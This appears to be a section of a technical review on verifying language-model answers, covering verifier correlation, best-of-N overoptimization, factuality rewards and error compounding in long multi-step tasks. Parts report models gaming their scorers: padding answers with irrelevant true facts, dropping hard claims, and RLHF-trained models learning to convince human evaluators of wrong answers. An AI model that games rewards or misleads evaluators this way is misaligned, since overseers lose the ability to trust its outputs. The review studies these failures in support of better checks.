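| Every correct answer passes 60% of the time | 46.0% | 52.6% | 36.3% |

A chain works well in the first row because correct answers that pass once will pass again. In the second row, the verifier sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects each correct answer, so a chain rejects most of them, while a majority vote can still accept an answer that fails some of the checks.

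On MATH-500, replacing one verifier call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct solutions and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. These are increases by factors of 1.026 and 1.052, so the condition for harm held on average. Nine calls lowered the attainable accuracy on 61% of questions, but the average over all questions barely changed. The share of questions for which the system returned a correct solution changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, depending on the number of samples.

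Nine calls did help on the science test GPQA. Acceptances of wrong answers fell by a quarter, and acceptances of correct ones rose by 7%. The share of questions the system answered correctly rose by 1.2 percentage points with 4 samples per question, 3.3 points with 16 and 4.8 points with 64. Iyengar predicted gains of 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points from β and α averaged over all questions. These predictions were too high because the averages did not account for how the judges' accuracy varied with difficulty. Predictions from each pilot question's own verdicts were within 0.2 points of the measured gains.

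### Looking for specific errors

Repeating the question "Is this answer correct?" gives a better estimate of how often a judge would reject an answer, but it doesn't make the judge any better at finding errors. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tried a more specific question on mathematical proofs. Their method, OSVerify, has four steps:

1. Divide the proof into two parts, then divide each part again if it is long enough.
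2. Ask a model to list possible errors in the whole proof and in each part, with the full text in view.
3. Ask a model 16 times about each possible error whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.
4. Reject the proof if the share of "serious" verdicts for any one error reaches a set threshold.

For comparison, they asked the same model 16 times whether the whole proof was valid and rejected the proof if the number of negative verdicts reached a threshold. They tried every threshold, including one, which is the all-accept rule. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected with gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, while rejecting at most 5% of valid proofs.

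| | Repeated judging | OSVerify | OSVerify with further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With β at 95%, the Putnam100 figures give a Λ of about 1.5 for repeated judging and 3.2 for OSVerify. On FirstProof-Eval, which contains research-level problems, OSVerify also rejected more invalid proofs than repeated judging at every token budget tested, so its advantage did not come only from using more compute. Repeated judging levelled off as the number of verdicts grew.

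OSVerify combines the two rules from the previous examples. It votes on each possible error, which reduces the risk that one mistaken verdict will cause a valid proof to be rejected. The proof must then pass the vote on every possible error on the list, as in a chain. Because the votes concern different errors, they are less likely to repeat one another than 16 verdicts on the whole proof would be.

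The researchers chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for scoring, so the figures are somewhat optimistic for both methods. The Putnam100 result needs extra caution because its valid proofs were official solutions and its invalid ones came from AI models, so a verifier might have distinguished them by style. In a separate case study with stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions remained valid after revision.

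All these tests used mathematics. Checking factual claims usually requires outside evidence, but the same procedure should still help decide what to look up.

### Building a chain from pilot data

Two verdicts per known error are enough for a first estimate of the correlation. Suppose a developer's pilot contains 150 wrong answers from the model she plans to use. She runs the verifier twice on each, at a temperature above zero. The verifier accepts 45 answers in each run, and 23 answers pass both times. Then ᾱ is 45/150, or 0.30, and m₂ is 23/150, or 0.153, so ρ is (0.153 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.3. With only 150 errors, the margin of error on ρ is about ±0.16. The estimate is precise enough to rule out independence but not to predict the accuracy of a long chain.

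In the same counts, a second call accepts 23 of the 45 errors that passed the first, or 51%, instead of 30%. To compare two different verifiers, the developer can count how many errors the second accepts among those that passed the first. She should do the same for correct answers, since the second verifier helps only if it accepts a larger share of them than of the errors.

If each verifier gives the same verdict wherever it stands in the chain, the order doesn't affect which answers pass. It does affect how much compute the chain uses, because an answer that one verifier rejects never reaches the next. Suppose a database lookup takes 1 unit of compute and rejects 20% of answers, while a model judge takes 10 units and rejects 30%. Running the lookup first takes 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 units per answer on average, and running the judge first takes 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 10.7 units. With two verifiers, the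 chain uses less compute if it starts with the one that has the lower ratio of compute to rejection rate. Here that ratio is 5 for the lookup and about 33 for the judge.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) applies the same idea to proofs. A model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and the system drops the proof as soon as a check finds an error. Three rounds take at most seven checks, and proofs rejected early take fewer. This was the most efficient of the three methods in the paper's experiments.

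Aksu proves that no chain of verifiers that all use the same evidence can be more accurate than the best possible decision based on that evidence. Developers should therefore look for a different source of evidence before adding another verifier of the same kind.

Adding a weaker verifier can remove more errors than adding another of the same kind, if the weaker one makes different mistakes. In the example with obvious and subtle errors, 300 of the 1,000 wrong answers passed the first verifier, and a second of the same kind left 210. Suppose the developer instead adds a database check that accepts half of the obvious errors and half of the subtle ones. That would leave 150 errors, fewer than the 183 left by three verifiers of the original kind.

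## How answers come to exploit the verifier

A pilot measures a verifier's false-accept rate, α, on answers that the verifier's scores have not influenced. That rate can rise once the scores affect which answers the system produces. This is an example of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A school judged by its exam results may drill its pupils on past papers, which makes the results a poorer guide to what the pupils know.

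A verifier's scores can affect answers through selection or training. In selection, or best-of-N, the system returns the highest-scoring sample. The model doesn't change, so only errors it already makes can get through. In training, the developer uses the score as a reward to update the model, so a rare kind of error can become its usual answer.

### When the highest score is a mistake

Suppose 30% of a model's samples are correct, and the verifier scores each of them 0.99. One sample in a thousand is a wrong answer that the verifier scores 1, and it scores all other wrong answers 0. This verifier is very good by the usual measures, since a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one 99.9% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of N samples gives a correct answer if at least one sample is correct and no wrong answer scores 1, which has a probability of 0.999ᴺ − 0.699ᴺ.

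| Samples | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer returned | 30% | 76% | 98% | 94% | 77% | 36% |

The first few samples help because they make it likely that at least one is correct. After about 16 samples, at least one is almost always correct, so each further sample mainly adds another chance of drawing an answer that the verifier overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this kind of decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They optimised answers against one trained scorer, both by picking the best of many samples and by reinforcement learning, and used a second, "gold" scorer to represent true quality. Picking the best sample took less change in the model's output than reinforcement learning did, both to improve the answers and to reach the point where further optimisation made them worse. Larger models gained less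 from the optimisation, but the gap between their two scores was about as wide as for smaller models.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how large the damage can be. Let ε be the verifier's typical scoring error (the root mean square) on ordinary samples from the model. If scores run from 0 to 1, then for large enough N the returned answer falls short of the model's good answers by at most

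C/N + √N × ε

up to constant factors and a logarithm. C measures how rare good answers are. If answers are simply right or wrong, it is 1/p, where p is the base accuracy.

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the samples. The second grows because picking the best of N can make an answer up to N times as likely as in a single sample. The average squared error on the returned answers can therefore be up to N times ε². In the example, ε² is about 0.001, so the guarantee is worthless once N reaches 1,000. Huang and colleagues also prove that this method gains less from a better scorer than the best possible method does. If the scoring error falls to an eighth, this method's worst-case shortfall at the best N falls only to about a quarter, while the best possible method's falls to an eighth.

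Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, avoids always picking the top score:

1. Draw N samples and score them.
2. Find the cut-off at which the samples' average excess over it equals a chosen constant γ, counting samples below the cut-off as zero.
3. Go through the samples, accept each with a probability proportional to its excess over the cut-off, and return the first one accepted.

This method makes no answer more than about 1/γ times as likely as in a single sample, so a rare overrated answer stays rare. With γ = 0.1 in the example, the cut-off is about 0.66, and the method returns a correct answer 99.7% of the time, however many samples the system draws. Picking at random among all answers that score above 0.9 would work equally well here, so an ordinary threshold can give much of the same protection.

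Huang and colleagues tested the remedy with Phi-3-Mini, a small model, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The table shows how accuracy changed from that of a single sample, for four scorers of increasing size.

| | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score of 8,192 | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| InferenceTimePessimism | +0.9% | +5.6% | +12.0% | +12.4% |

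The remedy prevented a loss with the weakest scorer but made little difference with the two best ones. Many of the differences on other tests could be due to chance. The comparison also favoured the remedy, because the researchers tuned γ but fixed N at 8,192. By their theory, picking the highest-scoring answer is close to optimal for right-or-wrong answers if N is well chosen. A developer can therefore start by plotting accuracy against N on her pilot and choosing an N near the peak.

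### Stronger models and fixed tests

Replacing the model with a better one can also raise α, even if nobody has optimised anything against the verifier. The standard tests in HumanEval accept 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's. Iyengar ranked 17 models by accuracy and by α on the HumanEval tasks, and the two rankings were almost the same (correlation 0.97). On MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, the correlation was 0.95 across ten models.

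A likely reason is that a strong model's remaining errors are subtle. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives the example of a program that should return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

Iyengar uses Stroebl and colleagues' data and calls his result a replication of theirs, but the two studies measure different things. Iyengar's α is the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. Stroebl and colleagues mainly report the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is higher for weaker models. Both results can be true. Suppose the tests accept every correct program, and each model writes 1,000 programs.

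| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 850 | 100 |
| Wrong programs | 150 | 900 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass (α) | 31% | 1.5% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 46 | 14 |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 5% | 12% |

The strong model is still the better choice, but a developer who measured α on the weak model and then switched to the strong one would expect 0.3% of passing programs to be wrong, when the true figure is 5%.

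Verifiers that give scores may be easier to correct than pass/fail tests, because the developer can reset the passing threshold instead of having to add more tests. Iyengar compared a larger and a smaller version of Llama-3.1 on MATH-500, using 19 trained scorers with fixed thresholds. For 16 of the scorers, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's. He then reset the thresholds so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, and the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. The larger model's answers apparently score higher whether they are right or wrong. This result is encouraging, but it rests on two models from the same family.

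These figures also weaken Aksu's claim in *Maestro Order* that α doesn't rise under optimisation when a verifier executes a specification. Aksu's reasoning is that the specification limits what the verifier can accept. The claim may hold for a complete specification, such as a formal proof checker's. Ordinary test suites cover only part of what a program should do, and their α clearly depends on who wrote the program.

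Retries lead to more false acceptances because most of them go to hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best number of attempts when accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. For all four models they compared, the best number was five or fewer, even if computation was free.

### Using the score as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, the verifier scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. If the verifier overrates some kind of wrong answer, repeated training can make such answers common. The risk is lower when the verifier only selects among samples, because the model's rate of producing such answers stays fixed.

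Earlier work on training from human preferences found that true quality follows a simple curve, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives as

R(d) = d × (a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and it measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The constants a and b depend on the scorer. Quality peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then declines, and the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The 2024 study found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate scorer. A correction for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

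### What models learn from factuality rewards

The obvious reward for factual accuracy is precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true. A model can raise it by writing less, as with FActScore, or by reciting true facts that don't address the question.

Both problems appear in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering and measured the results with the claim checker VeriScore. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The new answer format may explain part of the fall.

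Next, they trained the model on pairs of answers, one more precise than the other. They used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%, because more precise answers tend to be shorter. The training restored the detail, with 25.7 supported claims per answer, and raised precision to 67.8%. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the new answers over the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

For reinforcement learning, they used a reward with three parts:

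reward = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μW

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and the developer chooses the weights λ and μ. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The table shows averages over six tests.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
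|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision also gave the answers that the judge rated lowest. Chen and colleagues found that it added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

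Under this formula, padding can raise an answer's score. Adding twenty true but irrelevant claims to an answer with ten true, relevant ones raises the precision term from 10/11 to 30/31, a gain of 0.06. With λ = 0.1, the detail term adds another 0.10, so the total gain of 0.16 exceeds the 0.1 the answer could lose for being less relevant. With λ = 0.01, the total gain is only 0.07, so padding lowers the score if it makes the answer lose the judge's preference. This fits the table, where the version with the larger detail weight fell below 50% and the version with the smaller one stayed above it.

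When Chen and colleagues rewarded precision alone, the total number of claims fell only from about 46 to 40, and the number of supported claims rose. These results only partly support their warning that such a reward makes answers much shorter. The "+ 1" in the reward formula may have discouraged very short answers, since it gives a single true claim a reward of only 0.5, compared with 0.91 for ten.

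These gains in precision are large, but no human checked them. Both training and the final evaluation used VeriScore, though the evaluation ran it with different underlying models and used GPT-4o as the judge instead of the much smaller Llama model used for the reward. These changes make it less likely that the model merely learned one checker's quirks, but they don't rule it out.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards recall as well as precision. Recall is the share of relevant facts that an answer covers, so an answer can't score well by omitting most of them, and adding irrelevant facts doesn't raise its recall. The relevant facts come from a checklist prepared in advance, and a trained scorer judges whether the answer's claims are true. Training therefore needs no web searches, which makes the reward easier to compute, but the scorer may make the same factual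 errors as the model. For this reason, the final evaluation uses different measures, including a check of the claims against retrieved documents.

### Answers that persuade people

People who grade answers are verifiers too, and training a model on their approval can raise their false-accept rate. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Expert evaluators judged answers to reading questions and programming tasks from a model before and after RLHF. Wen and colleagues then compared these judgments with the correct verdicts, which could be determined automatically.

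One study found that RLHF made models better at convincing evaluators but did not improve their correctness as much. To measure how often people accepted wrong answers, the study used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Developers can do the same when comparing this rate, α, between two models. Otherwise α may appear to rise only because the better model's remaining errors are on harder questions.

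Judge models can also give high scores for qualities that have nothing to do with whether an answer is correct.

### A rise in α from 0.1 to 0.4

Suppose a model has a base accuracy of 70%, and its verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The developer trains the model on the verifier's verdicts. Base accuracy and the true-accept rate, β, stay the same, but the verifier now accepts 40% of the wrong answers. Of every 1,000 answers:

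| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 660 | 750 |
| Correct and accepted | 630 | 630 |
| Wrong and accepted | 30 | 120 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 4.5% | 16% |
| Likelihood ratio (Λ = β/α) | 9 | 2.25 |

The system now gives four times as many wrong answers as before and no more correct ones. Its acceptance rate has risen from 66% to 75%, however, so it seems to have improved if the developer looks only at that rate. To bring the error rate back to 4.5% with this verifier, the model's base accuracy would have to rise from 70% to about 90%.

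A fairly small audit would reveal the problem. In a hand check of 200 randomly chosen accepted answers from each version, about 9 should be wrong before training and 32 after it. The margin of error on the difference is about 6 percentage points, roughly half the actual difference. With only 50 answers from each version, the margin would be about 12 points, and chance could explain the result.

### Signs of trouble and what to do about them

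The clearest sign that answers are exploiting the verifier is that the acceptance rate or average score rises while audited accuracy does not. If precision rises while the number of supported claims falls, the model may be leaving out difficult claims. If the number of supported claims rises but readers like the answers less, the model may be padding them. Aksu suggests watching for a sudden rise in how often several verifiers all accept an answer while later checks find fewer correct answers. In programming, style may offer a weak clue, since Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the standard tests but failed the fuller ones also followed naming and commenting guidelines less well.

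The most important safeguard is an audited set that plays no part in training or selection. Stroebl and colleagues use extended programming tests for this purpose, and point out that they would have missed the false acceptances if the same standard tests had both selected and graded the programs. Like the questions set aside from the pilot, an audited set loses its value with repeated use, so the developer should add new questions regularly. The auditor should rely on something other than the training verifier, such as documents or human experts.

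Evidence from outside the model makes false claims harder to reward. When the reward used VeriScore's searches, unsupported claims fell by about half in every version except the one with a large weight on detail. Searching used to be too slow to use in the reward, but Chen and colleagues cut the time to check an answer from two minutes to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel. Searches don't show whether a true claim answers the question, however, so the reward also needs a measure of relevance. Among the versions they tested, the one combining precision with relevance produced the most preferred answers. A small weight on detail added about four supported claims per answer but lowered precision by one point.

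Keeping the model close to its starting point is a less certain remedy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton added a penalty for moving away from the original model, but it brought no measurable improvement in true quality for a given amount of movement. InferenceTimePessimism, which limits how far answers can move from the original distribution, is more promising as protection against a weak scorer, but the evidence for it comes from selecting answers, not from training the model.

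The developer should measure α and β again whenever she changes the model, and also reset the threshold if the verifier gives scores. Aksu proposes doing this continuously, with human spot-checks, and giving less weight to any verifier whose Λ drifts towards 1, where acceptance carries no information. This is sensible design advice, but Aksu supports it with theory and simulation, not tests on real models.

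If α has already risen, a second verifier that was not used in training can remove many of the new errors. In the example above, suppose a database check accepts 95% of the correct answers that reach it and 20% of the wrong ones. It would leave about 599 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, an error rate of 3.9%. If the developer then adds the database check to the reward, she will need to measure its α again after the next round of training.

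## Splitting a task into steps without multiplying its errors

In a task with several steps, a mistake in the first can spoil everything after it. A model writing a market report, for example, may have to find figures, convert them to one currency, compare them and write up the result. A developer can give each step to a separate call of the model and check the output before the next step begins. This can stop an error before anything depends on it, whereas splitting a finished text into claims finds errors only afterwards. But information can also get lost between steps, so splitting a task can give worse results than doing it in one call.

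### The serial rule

Suppose a task has n steps, all of them must be right, and errors are independent. If each step is right with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 100 steps that are each right 99% of the time, the task succeeds about 37% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same rule to calculate that a task's chance of success falls to s after ln s / ln p steps.

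| Step accuracy | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps before success falls to 50% | 7 | 69 | 693 | 6,931 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long feasible, even though it looks like a small gain on a test of single steps.

Real errors are rarely independent, but Aksu gives bounds that hold whether or not they are. The chance of success is at least 1 minus the sum of the steps' error rates, and at most the accuracy of the weakest step. For ten steps at 99% accuracy, the chance of success is between 90% and 99%, so adding up the error rates gives a cautious and fairly accurate estimate. For 100 such steps, the bounds are 0% and 99%, which are too far apart to be much use. The chance of success would reach 99% if all the errors fell in the same 1% of runs, perhaps because the model misread the instructions at the start of each of those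 runs.

### Whether errors really compound

Language models write coherent 1,000-token answers, so something must be wrong with the argument of some critics who apply the serial rule to single tokens. By that argument, an answer of that length would almost never be right if each token had a 1% chance of being wrong.

Arbuzov and colleagues think the mistake is to treat all tokens alike. In their model, K key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, have an error rate e₁, and the other tokens have a much lower rate e₂:

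P(correct) ≈ (1 − e₁)ᴷ × (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᴷ

If ten key tokens each have a 1% chance of error and the other 990 each have a 0.001% chance, a 1,000-token answer is right 90% of the time. If the number of key tokens stays at ten, a 2,000-token answer is right 89% of the time.

It is less clear whether the number of key tokens, K, stays at ten. They cite evidence that roughly 5% to 10% of tokens are key, and they describe that share as stable. But if the share is stable, K grows in proportion to length, and accuracy still decays exponentially. With 9% key tokens at a 1% error rate and no other errors, a 1,000-token answer is right 40% of the time and a 10,000-token answer about 0.01% of the time. They infer from experiments on compressing a model's context that K levels off, and they have not fitted the formula to data.

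Concentrating the same number of errors in fewer steps doesn't help either. Suppose a task has 100 steps with an average error rate of 1%. If the risk is spread evenly, the task succeeds 37% of the time. If two steps each fail half the time and the rest never fail, it succeeds 25% of the time, and if one step always fails, it never succeeds. However, when errors are concentrated, fewer steps need checks.

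A better objection to the serial rule is that it assumes mistakes are never corrected. If later checks correct nine errors in ten, the effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

### How past errors affect later steps

A model that works through many steps in one conversation faces a further problem, because its earlier outputs become part of its input. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a very simple task. They gave the model a dictionary that mapped common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any errors come from execution.

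All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history to make a chosen share of the earlier answers wrong. With a fully correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone did little to reduce their accuracy. Their accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. This controlled experiment demonstrates what the HalluHard conversations suggested, where incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later.

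Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped models that don't reason first. Asking the models to recheck their total at each turn had mixed results, partly because the rechecking used up the context window and introduced new arithmetic errors. Majority voting helped only slightly.

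Reasoning also let models do more in a single answer. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. GPT-5 with reasoning added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

Adding numbers is very different from real work, but Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three tests of software agents. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. The estimate is rough because it depends on their interpretation of why each run failed.

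### A vote that ends when one answer leads

If a system takes a vote on every step, most votes are wasted on steps that are easy for the model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) avoid this by drawing samples until one answer has k more votes than any other. An easy step then takes k samples, and only a disputed one takes more.

The accuracy of this rule is easy to derive for a step with two possible answers, where each sample is right with probability p. Consider a sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k. It contains j wrong votes and j + k right ones, so its probability is pʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʲ. Now swap every vote for its opposite. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer ahead by k, and its probability is pʲ(1 − p)ʲ⁺ᵏ. Whatever j is, the original sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. These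 are therefore the odds that the right answer wins, and the step succeeds with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At p = 0.99 and k = 2, the odds are 9,801 to 1. A task of 100 such steps succeeds 99% of the time, up from 37% without voting, and takes about 204 calls instead of 100. A best-of-three vote that stops once two samples agree would take about 202 calls but succeed only 97% of the time.

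The lead needed, k, grows slowly as the task gets longer. The table shows the smallest k that gives at least a 95% chance of finishing without an error.

| Step accuracy | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 8 | 4 | 3 |

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER around this vote and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure.

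MAKER combines three methods:

1. It splits the task into the smallest possible steps. Each call receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns one move and the new position.
2. It votes on each step until one answer leads by k. Two votes match only if both the move and the new position are identical.
3. It discards any response that is too long or badly formatted and draws another. The researchers call this red-flagging.

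Before the full run, they estimated the step accuracy of several models on a random subset of moves. Small models that don't reason at length made about as few errors per step as more expensive reasoning models. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, with k = 3 and a limit of 750 tokens per response. The system then completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

A lead of three requires at least three valid responses per step, so the run took more than 3.1 million calls. Most steps needed only three valid responses. The researchers estimate that using gpt-4.1-mini instead of the other commercial models saved thousands of dollars. In their theory, the total number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, because the required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

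Giving each call more steps would have been far more expensive. Two samples of a sequence match only if they match at every step, and a longer sequence is less likely to be fully correct. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises by a factor of about 1/pᵐ⁻¹ when each call handles m steps. At p = 0.99 and m = 500, that is about 150, even if the longer context doesn't make the model less accurate.

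Red-flagging mattered mainly because it reduced repeated errors. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. These long responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but without red-flagging, the first two votes were both wrong on noticeably more steps.

One step, number 10,241, took 18 votes. In the two wrong answers that the paper prints, the model read one of the stacks from the wrong end and made the same illegal move, placing disk 13 on a much smaller disk. The two answers described the resulting position differently, so they counted as separate answers and split the wrong votes. A few lines of code that reject any position with a larger disk on a smaller one would have caught both. Where such a check exists, it takes less compute and is safer than adding more votes.

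A short program can also solve the puzzle, but the experiment is useful because it shows that a language model can reliably execute a very long procedure. The researchers supplied the strategy, and all the steps were similar and about equally easy.

### Steps on which the model is always wrong

The formula for voting assumes that the model is right more often than not on every step. Suppose instead that each step has a 0.2% chance of being one where the model always gives the same wrong answer. A task of 100 steps avoids all such steps with probability 0.998¹⁰⁰, so it can't succeed more than 82% of the time, whatever k is. A task of 10,000 steps will almost certainly fail.

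A pilot test can easily miss a problem this rare. If a developer tests 500 steps and finds none on which the model always fails, the true share of such steps could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, which would limit success on a 100-step task to 55%.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like these in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places on a line of squares. As in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, they put the strategy in the prompt. For some puzzle sizes, a few steps had error rates above 50%, while most had rates near zero. The table shows how often each method solved the puzzle in 50 runs.

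| | o4-mini, n = 11 | n = 12 | n = 13 | GPT-5.2, n = 14 | n = 15 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves needed | 143 | 168 | 195 | 224 | 255 | 288 |
| One step per call | 14% | 0% | 0% | 36% | 0% | 4% |
| Same, with a lead-by-3 vote | 76% | 16% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a vote on each step, GPT-5.2 always failed at n = 15 but nearly always succeeded at n = 16, even though n = 16 takes more moves. The failure therefore came from particular steps rather than the length of the task, and drawing more votes on those steps would not have helped.

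LEAD, their own method, gives the model more context on difficult steps. It takes several votes on the next move and accepts it if they all agree. If they don't, it asks the model for the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it, and counts each sequence's move at the current position as a vote. It continues until one move leads by three votes. Planning ahead can expose a bad move because the moves that follow it stop making sense.

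This works only if the first votes disagree, so LEAD would still accept a mistake that the model makes every time. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models had trouble with largely different steps, so including a second model in the first vote might catch some unanimous mistakes, though they did not test this. The hardest moves also show that the smallest possible steps are not always best, because a step can be too small to contain the information needed to see that it is wrong.

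### What changes in open factual work

Unlike a puzzle, a factual report usually has no known rules, no fixed strategy, and no current position that contains everything the next step needs. Suppose a user asks which of a company's factories is the most dangerous, and the system splits the task into looking up each factory's injury count and picking the highest.

The plan itself may be wrong. Suppose factory A had 30 injuries among 1,000 workers and factory B had 20 among 400. B is more dangerous because its injury rate is higher, but a system that plans to compare only the number of injuries will choose A even if it carries out every step perfectly. If the plan is right 90% of the time and the final combination of results is right 95% of the time, independently, the system can't succeed more than 86% of the time, no matter how carefully it votes on the steps in between.

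A system can also vote on plans. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini split multiplication problems into simpler ones and vote on each proposed split, each partial answer and each way of combining the results. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems tested and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit ones. A wrong plan for multiplication usually produces a visibly odd subproblem, but wrong plans for other tasks can look sensible. For example, most samples may propose comparing injury counts instead of rates, and the vote would then choose that plan.

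Facts can also get lost between steps. For example, the source may say that factory B opened in July, so its 20 injuries cover only half a year. If the lookup step passes on only the number 20, no later step can correct for the shorter period. Short contexts protect a model from its earlier mistakes, as the running-sum experiments showed, but they also remove details that seemed unimportant. It makes sense for each step to pass on the figure with its date, unit, source and any qualification.

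Some steps have no reliable check. For example, a search may not settle whether two factories define an injury in the same way, because that takes judgement. Votes can also split when a step's correct answer can be written in many ways. *DIANOIA* (2026) gives this as the reason that taking five samples and voting raised accuracy by only 2.0 points on a programming test and 0.5 points on a test of calling software functions.

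Finally, the system can combine correct results wrongly, for example by comparing injuries per 100 workers at one factory with injuries per million hours at another. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) offers some evidence on this kind of error. The task was to work out the sales tax on cross-border transactions, which involves five decisions: the type of product, the country whose rules apply, the rate, any exemption, and whether the seller or the buyer must account for the tax. Santos kept the model, tools and decisions the same and changed only how many workers (calls with their own instructions) shared them.

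One worker was right in 72% of cases and five workers in 77%, while the two arrangements in between both reached 83%. The earliest mistake tended to be in choosing the country when there was one worker, and in the last decision, which depends on all the others, when there were five. Santos then inserted one false record in the correct format, so a format check would not have caught it. The record lowered accuracy in every arrangement, especially where the work was most finely divided, probably because each worker saw less information that could contradict it.

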